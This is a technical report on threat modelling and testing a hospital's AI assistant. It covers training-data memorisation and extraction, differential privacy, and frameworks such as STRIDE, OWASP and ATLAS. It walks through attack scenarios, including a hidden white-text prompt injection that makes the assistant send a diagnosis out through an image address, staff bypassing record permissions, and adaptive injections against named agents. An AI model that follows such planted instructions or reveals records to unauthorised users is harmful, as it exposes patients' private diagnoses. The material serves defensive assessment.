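Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that training data could be extracted from a language model in practice. They generated text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found memorised licences, computer code and other duplicated text even without a prompt (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, 2026). This early work recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The researchers could do this by using the model, without inspecting its weights.

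The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success if it produces the other 50 exactly. But a good model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen, because the wording is predictable. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. If there are N of these unseen passages, or controls, the test gives each training passage the value

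p = (1 + number of controls with a probability at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that very few unseen passages are as probable as this one, so memorisation is a better explanation than predictability.

One test used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, to compare completions of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff with completions of 5,000 from afterwards. Given 50 tokens, the model completed the next 10 correctly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was ordinary prediction. With 50-token completions, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. An assessor who counts short matches will therefore substantially overestimate memorisation.

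Average memorisation rates can also hide large differences between documents. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data. They used newer books by the same authors as controls.

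Much of the memorised text would be very hard to extract just by asking for it. If a passage has probability *q* of appearing in one attempt, its chance of appearing at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so a 95 per cent chance takes about 3/*q* attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, Cooper and colleagues counted only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* as extractable word for word, or 18.7 per cent if they allowed small errors. At the lowest probabilities that still indicated memorisation, an attacker would need longer than the age of the universe to extract the text.

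These tests use open models, which researchers can examine closely. Companies add safeguards to the models they host, but in 2025 Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026) extracted long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models, including nearly all of one book.

Models leak less training data in ordinary use than under a deliberate attack, with one exception. Barmina and colleagues compared the outputs of three open models, including OLMo 3 32B, with the full training data. When they attacked the models by prompting them with the opening of a training document, the longest passage that an output shared with the training data averaged 25 to 32 tokens. With everyday sentences, or sentences on subjects close to the training data, it averaged 13 to 18. But with no prompt, or a single common word, the models reproduced about as much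 as under attack, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and data. Most of this was duplicated licences, code and templates. In a hospital, such repetition would be harmless unless the text described a patient.

### Models trained on patient notes

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, provide the closest evidence for the hospital's case. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. They then asked the model to write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information to represent different attackers.

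An attacker who knew only a patient's age, sex, job and family situation learned almost nothing, because the model's indications of sensitive diagnoses were close to chance. When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, all of which might be on an appointment letter, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes in 95.9 per cent of attempts. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, so details of one visit could bring out text from several others.

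Ronaghi and colleagues also measured whether the model revealed diagnoses in different words. They used AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the appointment details, the model scored 0.82 for HIV and 0.91 for abortion. The HIV score was 0.32 lower, or about chance, for comparison patients who had a similar age, sex and number of notes but whose records were not in the training data. The model had therefore learned facts about individuals and was not just inferring diagnoses from age and sex.

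The risk in practice is harder to judge, partly because the scores cover only outputs that mentioned the condition. When the model attributed an abortion to a patient from the training data, it was right 98 per cent of the time, but about half the patients in that test had had one, compared with about 8 per cent of the full training group. If the model made errors at the same rate in the full group, only about four in five of these attributions would be correct, though an attacker might still believe them all.

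Not all of the copied text was revealing, because 36 per cent of the memorised tokens came from templates, such as standard lists of normal findings. The notes still contained names, every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had no further training as a chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that a model can leak patients' diagnoses, but its rates may not apply to another hospital.

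Fine-tuning on a smaller set of records can leak data too. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They then prompted the model with part of each record and found 3,192 identifying details from the records in its 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. These could include doctors' names and visit dates, so the total does not show how many patients were exposed. Few outsiders would have the partial records used as prompts.

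Removing names before training would have reduced this leakage but probably not ended it. Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed. They also found another 98 sensitive details that fell outside the software's categories, including drug use and a death in the family. Such software could also miss these details in the training records.

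### Repetition, model size and later training

Models memorise more when they are larger and when text appears more often in their training data. In Li and colleagues' tests on clinical guidelines, 10.5 per cent of outputs from a medical model with 7 billion weights contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of training text, compared with 21.8 per cent for one with 70 billion. Memorising guidelines can be useful, because a doctor may want the exact wording.

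Developers can reduce memorisation by removing repeated text before training (deduplication). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) explains that removing only exact copies is not enough, because models can also piece a passage together from several similar versions. Medical notes contain many such versions because doctors often copy an earlier note and edit it. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5 per cent of the memorised passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Even careful deduplication would leave some repetition, since a long illness comes up at almost every visit in slightly different words.

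Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem of memorisation either. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but diagnostic accuracy was highest after the seventh. The most accurate version of the model had therefore memorised some of the patients' records.

Further training on other material is a poor way to delete what a model has learned. Li and colleagues compared the guideline passages that a model reproduced before and after fine-tuning for a new task. Of the passages that either version reproduced, both reproduced between 62 and 87 per cent, depending on the length of the prompt. Barmina and colleagues found only a modest drop in long copied passages after a model had trained on another 30 billion tokens. A third of those tokens came from the original collection, so the model may have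 relearned some of the old text.

A fine-tuned model can contain data that the organisation fine-tuning it has never seen. *Inherited Weights* (2026) includes memorised training data among the things a model inherits from the one it was built on, whatever label the new owner gives the model. If the hospital adapted the vendor's model, the adapted model could contain the vendor's training data as well as the hospital's.

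### Differential privacy

Deduplication and the removal of names make leaks less likely but don't set a limit on them. Differential privacy does, by making the finished model depend very little on any one unit of data, such as one patient's records. Suppose that D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one unit, A is a training procedure that includes some randomness, and S is any set of models it could produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

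P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here *e* is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one unit can change the probability of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1, including a patient's records can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 2, the limit is about 7.4 times, and if ε is 8, it is almost 3,000 times. These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage can be much lower.

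To achieve differential privacy, the developer limits how much each training example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-weight Google model pre-trained entirely this way, with an ε of at most 2. Its developers tried to extract text from about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. They detected some in all the earlier Gemma models, which Google had trained without differential privacy.

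A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a document that appears several times in the training data counts as several units. If a patient's data fill *k* units, ε for that patient can be *k* times as large. Ronaghi and colleagues' experiment averaged about 37,000 tokens per patient, or 36 such sequences. An ε of 2 per sequence could therefore mean an ε of 72 per patient, which guarantees practically nothing. A hospital that buys a "differentially private" model should ask what the unit is before it asks about ε. In 2025 NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations with such checks.

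Differential privacy also makes models less capable. VaultGemma answered 11.2 per cent of questions correctly in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8 per cent for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that privately trained models also tend to replace missing facts with false ones. They fine-tuned the same model on new Wikipedia articles with different values of ε and had it write about the articles' subjects. For AI topics, 37.7 per cent of its factual claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8 per cent with an ε of 16 and 31.6 per cent with an ε of 8. The original model, which had not seen the articles, got 32.9 per cent, so training with an ε of 8 brought no measurable benefit.

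Differential privacy conflicts with the purpose of the hospital's assistant, which has to reproduce facts about individual patients to answer questions about them. The method is designed to prevent a model from learning such facts. It would suit a model that only needed general patterns, such as how the hospital's doctors write discharge summaries.

### Which level the weights should take

If a hospital fine-tuned a model on patient records, it would have to give the new weights a sensitivity level. A strict policy would assign them the highest level of anything in the training data. This is similar to "system high" operation on government computers that hold secrets at several levels. Everything on such a computer is treated as having the top level, and every user needs clearance for all of it, even if their work requires only part. A person must review an unclassified memo on a Secret computer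 before it can move to an unclassified one, because nobody trusts the computer to separate secret from unclassified material reliably. The same reasoning applies to weights, since no known method can sort them into sensitive and harmless parts.

Applied literally, the strict rule would give almost every commercial model a high level, because some sensitive data can remain in the training text even after filtering, as VaultGemma's developers acknowledge. This would cause the usual problems of over-labelling. Applying the rule to outputs would also be very expensive, because a person would have to review each answer about visiting hours before the public could read it.

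Aggregation can make even the strict level too low. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes a US Army model trained only on unclassified, public text. Its developers thought it very unlikely to produce secret material but warned that aggregation is a risk with any language model. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) similarly suggested that future models might infer military or business secrets from many documents. The concern is plausible, but neither work measured how often this happens.

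The lenient answer treats weights as derived data and grades them by what someone could recover. VaultGemma's developers support part of this reasoning. They say a model does not "contain" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but memorises attributes of the data that sometimes allow it to generate the original text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court found instead that memorised works in a model can be infringing copies. That case was under appeal in January 2026. A copyright ruling does not decide how a hospital should label patient data, but this one weakens the argument that weights are only numbers.

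The main objection to the lenient answer is that a failed attack proves very little. Cooper and colleagues stress that their test limits false claims of memorisation but doesn't measure how much memorised text it misses. Attacks also become more efficient. The same researchers mention a newer procedure that can extract some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. If such an attack were discovered, a hospital could raise the label on its own copy of the weights, but it couldn't recall a model it had already released.

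Someone with the weights can also learn things about the training data that a search for copied text would miss. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to select documents similar to the fine-tuning data from a public collection. In a test on sorting news articles, a new model trained on the selected documents was 80 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for one trained on randomly chosen documents and a benchmark of 88 per cent for the real data. The method recovered much of the data's usefulness for training without recovering the original articles.

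On this evidence, the hospital should start with the strict level for any weights trained on its records. It should not lower the level just because attacks failed. It needs a stronger reason, such as patient-level differential privacy with a small ε. Keeping its copy of an openly available model secret would protect nobody, because anyone can already download and attack the same weights.

### Keeping patient records in retrieval

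The hospital can avoid most of this problem by leaving patient records out of training and having the assistant retrieve them when needed. Yi and Yang go further and suggest making high-risk data technically unavailable for both training and inference (running the finished model). If patient records counted as high-risk, this would rule out even the retrieval version of the assistant.

With retrieval, the inventory lists patient records in the document store, its index, the prompts, the outputs, the logs and any conversation memory, all of which would have a high confidentiality rating. The weights contain whatever the vendor trained on, but none of the hospital's records. Fine-tuning would add the fine-tuning set, the new weights and any intermediate versions saved during training. These and all their backups would also have a high rating.

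Errors in a record are easier to correct when a model retrieves the record than when it has been fine-tuned on it. Suppose a clerk enters an HIV diagnosis in the wrong patient's file. With retrieval, staff can correct the file, update the index and clear any conversation memory that mentions the diagnosis, and the assistant's next answer can be correct. Copies in the logs are deleted when the retention period ends. A model fine-tuned on the file might still produce the false diagnosis, and the hospital could reliably remove it only by retraining the model.

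Retrieval also lets the hospital give different people access to different records, because software can check whether a user may see a document before placing it in the prompt. If the hospital fine-tuned the model on the records instead, all 2,000 staff would share the same weights. A porter who found an appointment letter could try the attack that Ronaghi and colleagues tested, even without access to the records system.

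The assistant as a whole keeps its high confidentiality rating, because patient data still pass through it and reach the vendor. The hospital's contract also has to prohibit the vendor from training on prompts, outputs, logs or stored conversations. Without that clause, the vendor could put patient records into the weights, and the hospital's inventory would be wrong even though the hospital had changed nothing.

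## Identifying the attacks and failures to assess

A labelled inventory shows what the hospital could lose, but not how. To work that out, the assessors write attack scenarios.

### From the inventory to a scenario

For each place in the inventory, the assessors ask how the data there could lose confidentiality, integrity or availability, and who could cause this. Natanzi and Tang list seven kinds of attacker. Some can only type prompts, and some send large numbers of queries and adapt them based on the answers. Others plant content that the system may later read, influence training data, supply fine-tuning data or updates, or tamper with model files and software before delivery. Insiders misuse access they already have.

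The hospital's inventory has nine places, so three aims and seven attackers give 189 combinations, not counting accidents. Assessors can discard many of them quickly. For example, the hospital does not fine-tune the model, so it has no fine-tuning set to poison. Assessors can group other combinations that share a weakness. If one stolen administrator password would open the document store, its index and the logs, a single scenario can cover all three.

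A scenario has to be specific enough to test. "The assistant leaks data" is too vague, but "a porter with no access to patient records learns a diagnosis by asking the assistant" identifies the attacker, the route and the result that would count as success. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) describes a trial with a looser definition of success, in which an attack on a customer-service chatbot succeeded if the chatbot strayed from its task, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. A hospital would want to count these outcomes separately, because an assistant can stray from its task without revealing a diagnosis.

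Some things worth protecting do not appear in a data inventory. The British Government Security Group's guidance, *Assessing the importance of service assets*, covers applications and infrastructure as well as information. Microsoft adds users' trust and the correctness of the system's responses. Assessors who only work through the hospital's data stores could easily forget correctness, because it is not stored anywhere.

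### The six threats in STRIDE

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999 as a checklist of six kinds of threat, whose initials form its name. The table applies them to large models, with some examples from *STRIDE-AI* and from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents.

| Threat | General meaning | With a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone pretends to be another person or system | An intruder logs in as a nurse, or a fake copy of the vendor's service collects prompts |
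| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | An attacker poisons the training data, edits a stored document or swaps the model for an altered one |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and nobody can prove otherwise | A doctor denies having looked up a neighbour, and the logs do not show who asked |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains information they should not have | The model reveals memorised records, retrieved documents or hidden instructions |
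| Denial of service | Someone makes a system unavailable | An attacker sends long, expensive requests until the service stops or the budget runs out |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone does more than their permissions allow | A user gets the assistant to fetch closed records, or an agent spends more than its budget |

Researchers disagree about what elevation of privilege means for a model. *STRIDE-AI* counts any bypass of the model's safety training, while *Who is the 'I' in AI?* counts an agent that exceeds its delegated authority. The narrower meaning is more useful to the hospital, because a user who persuades the assistant to write something offensive has broken a rule but gained no access. Assessors should still record such failures, but separately.

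One attack can also involve several threats. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of attacks on real systems, lists impersonating a user under spoofing, tampering, disclosure and denial of service, because an intruder with a stolen login could attempt all of them. The choice of heading matters little as long as the assessors record the scenario.

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for beginners, who might otherwise overlook a whole category of threat, but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) illustrates this limitation in an early medical application. It applies STRIDE to a doctor's assistant built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gives one general threat for each letter, such as access with fake credentials. To test that threat,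 a tester would still need to know whose credentials were faked and what data or functions they gave access to.

STRIDE also has no natural category for accidents. If a model outputs a made-up dose, the patient may be injured even though nobody has tampered with anything.

### What OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of serious security risks in software. For its latest list on applications built with large language models, OWASP (2026) drew on hundreds of experts and records of thousands of incidents. It ranks the risks as follows:

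1. Prompt injection.
2. Sensitive information disclosure.
3. Excessive agency, where a system can do more than its task requires.
4. Supply chain, meaning compromised models or software from outside.
5. Data and model poisoning.
6. Unbounded consumption of computing power or money.
7. Misinformation, meaning false but credible output that influences a decision or action.
8. Hidden context exposure, where users obtain instructions or other material that the system was meant to hide.
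9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical index used in retrieval.
10. Improper output handling, where other software trusts the model's output without checking it.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that expert votes account for three-quarters of OWASP's ranking and incidents for one-quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that organisations work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks become public. This is plausible, but victims may also fail to notice the attacks, or experts may overestimate them. The incident data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

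The opposite happened with misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. For a hospital that answers questions about drugs, it probably matters even more than its seventh place suggests. The hospital should therefore use the list to check for omissions but not adopt its order.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a different kind of catalogue called ATLAS. It describes how attackers behave through tactics (what they want to achieve at each stage), techniques (how they do it) and case studies. In November 2025 it contained 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. MITRE now updates it monthly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes many additions on agents.

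OWASP's list helps developers decide which weaknesses to deal with first. ATLAS helps defenders work out the steps of an attack but doesn't rank them by importance. It does record how strong the evidence for each technique is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explain that "feasible" techniques have worked in a research setting, which is weaker evidence than a real attack. Because ATLAS deals with adversaries, an assessor who used only ATLAS could miss a wrong dose that no attacker caused. OWASP's misinformation entry would cover that error.

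Mapping several attacks step by step can also show which steps they share. When MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous supervision, it looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on. If several of the hospital's scenarios depend on the same step, blocking that step would stop them all.

### Why the same model can be safe in one place and unsafe in another

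These catalogues are general, so the assessors have to find out which entries apply to their own system. Natanzi and Tang's description of a deployment, S = (M, C, D, T, A, H), helps because it separates the model from the rest of the deployment. The table describes three possible hospital systems that use the same model.

| Part | Leaflet chatbot | Staff assistant | Assistant that can also act |
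|---|---|---|---|
| M: model | The vendor's model | The same | The same |
| C: context | The question and leaflet passages | The question and passages from leaflets, rotas and records | The same, plus the results of its actions |
| D: data | Public leaflets | Leaflets, rotas and patient records | The same |
| T: tools | Leaflet search | Search of all three collections | Search, email and rota editing |
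| A: authority | Read public text | Read records on behalf of staff | Also send emails and change shifts in a user's name |
| H: oversight | A pharmacist approves each leaflet | Staff check answers before acting on them | A manager approves shift changes, but nobody checks emails |

Suppose each system reads a document containing a hidden instruction to email a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, and the model tries to follow it in all three. The leaflet chatbot has no diagnosis to send. The staff assistant may have one in its context, but it has no email tool. The assistant that can also act has both, and nobody checks the message before it leaves, so the email is sent.

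Security specialists call this last system a confused deputy because a stranger's text leads it to use the authority a nurse has lent it for the stranger's purposes. Natanzi and Tang judge that risks become most urgent where untrusted content, private data and external actions come together. Removing any one of these would block the email attack, but the leaflet chatbot could still give somebody the wrong dose, so whether a system is safe can depend on the scenario.

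A vendor's test report on the model covers only M, so the hospital has to examine the other five parts and the connections between them. Microsoft reports that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. For example, the records system might check who is asking and the assistant might check that the user has logged in, while neither checks whether that user is allowed to see the requested record.

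### Starting from the work the model does

Assessors can also begin with the organisation's work instead of its data. *Research on large model security risk assessment system based on business scenarios* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a framework and applies it to a model that answers questions about electricity dispatch, the work of balancing and directing power across a grid. Some of the researchers work for companies linked to the power industry in southern China.

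The framework has three dimensions:

- security capabilities
- the model's modalities, meaning the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text or images
- the model's roles and interactions in the business

Wei and colleagues identify assets through the business that the model serves, then analyse the risks to both. The same manual, with the same confidentiality level, could therefore matter much more in one use than in another. A wrong answer about how to isolate a power line may lose a trainee a mark in an exam, but it could help cause a blackout if the model gives it to a dispatcher during an emergency.

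With this approach, assessors also consider what happens after the model answers. Wei and colleagues warn that one failure can set off others through a chain of business interactions, and that an assessor who examines each data store separately might miss this. They conclude that the power-industry trial verified that the framework is comprehensive, accurate and feasible. One trial by the framework's own developers is good evidence that people can use it, but weak evidence that it finds every important risk or would work equally well in a hospital.

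### Three scenarios for the hospital

The staff assistant has no email tool, but an injected document might still leak a diagnosis outside the hospital. Suppose a stranger posing as a clinic sends a referral letter with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background. The instruction tells the assistant to end its answer with an image whose web address contains the patient's diagnosis. A clerk files the letter in the patient's record. When a nurse later asks for a summary of the record, the system places both the letter and the diagnosis in the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, the nurse's browser tries to load the image and thereby sends the diagnosis to the stranger's server, without the nurse clicking anything. According to Invicti, OWASP's entry on improper output handling now covers this route.

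For the attack to work, the letter has to enter the record, the search has to retrieve it, the model has to follow its instructions, and the browser has to load images from unknown sites. Assessors can examine each step separately. The patient records are rated highly confidential, so assessors already know a successful attack could be very serious.

A single altered leaflet could lead the assistant to give wrong dosage guidance. Arthritis patients who take methotrexate usually take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Somebody with a stolen editing account could change "once a week" to "once a day" in the hospital's leaflet. A nurse who asks the assistant about the drug could then get the false answer and pass it on to a patient. This is one of the leaflets that need a high integrity rating.

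The same harm could occur without an attacker. The index might still contain an outdated leaflet after staff corrected the original, or the model might misread a correct one. Comparing the stored leaflets with the approved versions would reveal the edited text, but not a mistake the model makes when it answers. The assessors therefore need a separate scenario for each cause.

Staff can gain excessive access through the assistant without a stolen password or a hidden instruction. The assistant searches the records through its own account, which can open every file because doctors need it to. A porter who cannot open patient records could ask why his neighbour is on ward 6, and the assistant would retrieve her notes and answer. Similarly, a nurse who may open records only on her own ward could use the assistant to read those on another. Natanzi and Tang identify this bypassing of document permissions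 as the main risk for internal assistants and recommend checking access before retrieval. With 2,000 staff, the hospital has to expect some to be curious about neighbours, colleagues and former partners.

### Harms that involve no sensitive data

All three scenarios start from data in the inventory. The main objection to assessing AI by data classification is that some serious harms don't start there. A public chatbot that holds no private data would get a low confidentiality rating, but a criminal could still use it to plan a cyberattack on someone whose data isn't in the chatbot operator's inventory.

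Such misuse already happens. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that had used AI models for cyber operations, and found activity at every stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. It rated 33 per cent of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year it studied, and 56 per cent in the second. Anthropic used its own rating method, and changes in which accounts it detected could explain part of the increase.

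Agents can also do damage without revealing secrets. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model malfunction, and traces them to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. A hospital agent that misread an order for 10 boxes of gloves as 1,000 would waste money even without an attacker or a leak.

Data classification can cover some of these cases, because it rates integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. If an agent deletes a rota, the rota's ratings indicate how much harm that could do. But the ratings are much less helpful when the harm comes from an action in the world, such as a robot trolley hitting a patient.

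Assessing capability and authority separately from data sensitivity answers the objection better. Capability is what the model can do when asked, such as finding a flaw in software. Authority is what a particular deployment permits it to do, such as placing orders. The public chatbot could have high capability but little authority and no sensitive data. The glove-ordering agent needs little capability to do harm because it has authority to spend money. An assessor who looked only at data sensitivity would rate both systems too low.

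Authority is the easier of the two to assess. Microsoft's questions for designers include which tools the system can invoke, whether it acts autonomously, and how the organisation enforces human approval. But a list of permissions can miss dangerous combinations. A tool that reads web pages and a tool that sends emails may each seem harmless, but together they can let an attacker use a malicious page to send messages in a user's name.

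Capability is harder to assess because it depends on the prompts, tools and further training that people use to bring it out. A model may fail a test only because the testers didn't find the right method. The hospital probably lacks the expertise to test for dangerous cyber skills, so it would have to rely largely on the model's developer, which may have its own capability thresholds for release. There is also no agreed way to compare a model's usefulness to criminals with a leak of patient records, especially when the victims of the crime have no connection with the hospital.

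Treating the parts of a deployment as separate inputs helps least when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can test the model, but each new user chooses the context, data, tools, authority and oversight. The developer must therefore decide whether to release the model without knowing five of the six parts of the deployment, and it cannot recall the weights if a user chooses badly.

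## Testing how often attacks succeed and data leak

Testing an attack scenario measures how often the attack works when somebody tries it. The scenario's likelihood also depends on how often people will try, and estimating that requires different evidence.

### From a scenario to a success rate

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a porter who cannot open patient records can learn a diagnosis from the assistant. Its testers create a porter's account and add invented patients to the document store, so that no real patient's data are at risk. Each invented record contains a diagnosis and a made-up word that appears nowhere else. If that word appears in an answer to the porter's account, the record has leaked. Very simple software can check for the word.

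Past failures are a good source of further scenarios. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes seven tasks that its developers rebuilt from mistakes they had seen models make. In one, an AI agent replies in a chat channel shared by two customers and must not reveal anything about one customer to the other. In another, a calm, senior-sounding user asks the agent to delete records that the company must keep. The hospital could also build scenarios from its own incident reports, although these won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

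The test also needs legitimate requests, such as a nurse asking about a patient on her own ward. Without them, an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents send passwords and other secrets to the wrong place, found that restrictive policies can reduce leaks by making agents less willing to act at all. Having agents explicitly verify the destination could reduce leaks and help them finish genuine tasks.

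For each scenario, the testers write many attempts, from a blunt question to a long conversation with a plausible excuse. They run these on the whole system, with the permissions and filters that staff will have, and record the model version and settings. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an attempt that fails once may succeed the next time. The testers repeat attempts for this reason, starting a new session each time.

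Testers should define a leak before they see any of the model's answers. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) contains written criteria for a model that judges whether another model has leaked secrets. Under these criteria, sharing confidential documents with an outsider counts as a leak, but discussing the fact that a confidential project exists does not. This definition suits engineering drawings. A hospital needs a stricter one, because confirming that someone has a file at the HIV clinic already reveals too much.

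The choice of leak rate also matters. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) defines one rate as the share of sensitive items that leak and another as the share of runs in which anything leaks. If each of 100 conversations involves 20 sensitive facts and reveals one of them, the first rate is 5 per cent and the second is 100 per cent. The second is closer to the porter's chance of learning something. Averages across scenarios can also mislead. If 19 scenarios never leak and one always does, the average is only 5 per cent, so the hospital should report every scenario separately.

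### How little a zero proves

If *k* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is *k*/*n*. This estimate is zero when no attempt succeeds, even though the true rate may be higher.

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An assistant that leaks in 1 per cent of attempts would therefore get through a 300-attempt test without a leak about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. When no attempt succeeds, testers conventionally set the upper limit on *p* at the value for which the chance of *n* failures is 5 per cent. This limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small.

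| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Published tests often include only a small number of attempts per scenario. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an attacker tried to get confidential vendor assessments from a compliance assistant and failed in all 15 attempts against each of three models. The true success rate against any of them could still be 18 per cent. In another scenario, the attacker obtained session data from Gemini in 3 of 15 attempts and from GPT-5.4 in none. This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is safer, because if the two models were equally vulnerable, three successes in 30 attempts would all fall on the same model about 22 per cent of the time.

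The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 300 rewordings of one trick would not be. If the hospital wrote ten versions of each of 30 ideas, and the ten versions of each idea always succeeded or failed together, it would in effect have made only 30 attempts. The upper limit would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

### Attackers who adapt

Even if the attempts are independent, the 1 per cent limit applies only to attempts like those in the test. A real attacker can read a refusal, change the wording and try again.

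*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents against fixed prompt injections and against injections revised in response to the agent. On 1,024 tasks, the fixed injections succeeded between 0.49 and 4.00 per cent of the time. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack as they went, success rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and between 79 and 95 per cent against the other five. Fixed injections had succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at 0.49 per cent compared with 2.05 per cent for Sonnet 5, so a buyer who relied on the fixed test would have chosen the agent that was easier for a persistent attacker to defeat.

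If every attempt on every task had the same chance of success as the original injection, 64 attempts would have succeeded on about 27 per cent of tasks for GPT-5.5 and 73 per cent for Sonnet 5. The actual figure was much higher for GPT-5.5 and much lower for Sonnet 5, probably because adaptation helps and because attacks on some tasks fail however many times they are tried. The hospital therefore has to test directly how often persistent attackers succeed, because a simple formula can't reliably predict it.

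The attackers in this experiment could use an automatic check to see when they had succeeded, which real attackers may not have. A stranger who hides instructions in a referral letter may never see the assistant's answer, and sending 64 strange letters would attract attention. But a porter who types instructions directly into the assistant sees every answer immediately.

The attacker's goal also affects the result. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that pursued a fixed goal with injections that aimed for a wrong outcome close to the user's own task. In one set of tests, the fixed-goal injections never succeeded against Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. The injections that aimed for a nearby wrong outcome succeeded 6.2, 16.0 and 14.7 per cent of the time, respectively, with one attempt, and 16.5, 41.0 and 35.3 per cent with three. For the hospital, a slightly wrong dose is this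 kind of outcome, and a test that only looked for stolen data would miss it.

A sensible test plan includes a fixed set of attack attempts and a few skilled testers who have a set number of days and may adapt their approach. The fixed set lets the hospital compare versions of the assistant, and the testers give a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

### Whether models respect access rights

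Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, tested a case similar to the porter's. They invented a company with 45,233 employees and told each model that employees could see only their own data, unless they worked in the personnel department or supervised the person concerned. Each prompt contained the record of the employee in question and those of five others. The model had to reply with either the requested fact or a fixed refusal sentence, so software could grade nearly all the answers by comparing text.

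Seven models answered three sets of 3,500 questions. Grok-2 did best, with 80.5 per cent correct overall, but it handled only 65.5 per cent of unauthorised requests correctly. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, correctly answered 97.5 per cent of legitimate requests and handled 24.1 per cent of unauthorised ones correctly, so it gave data to most people who asked. When users lied about who they were, no model handled more than 51 per cent of requests correctly.

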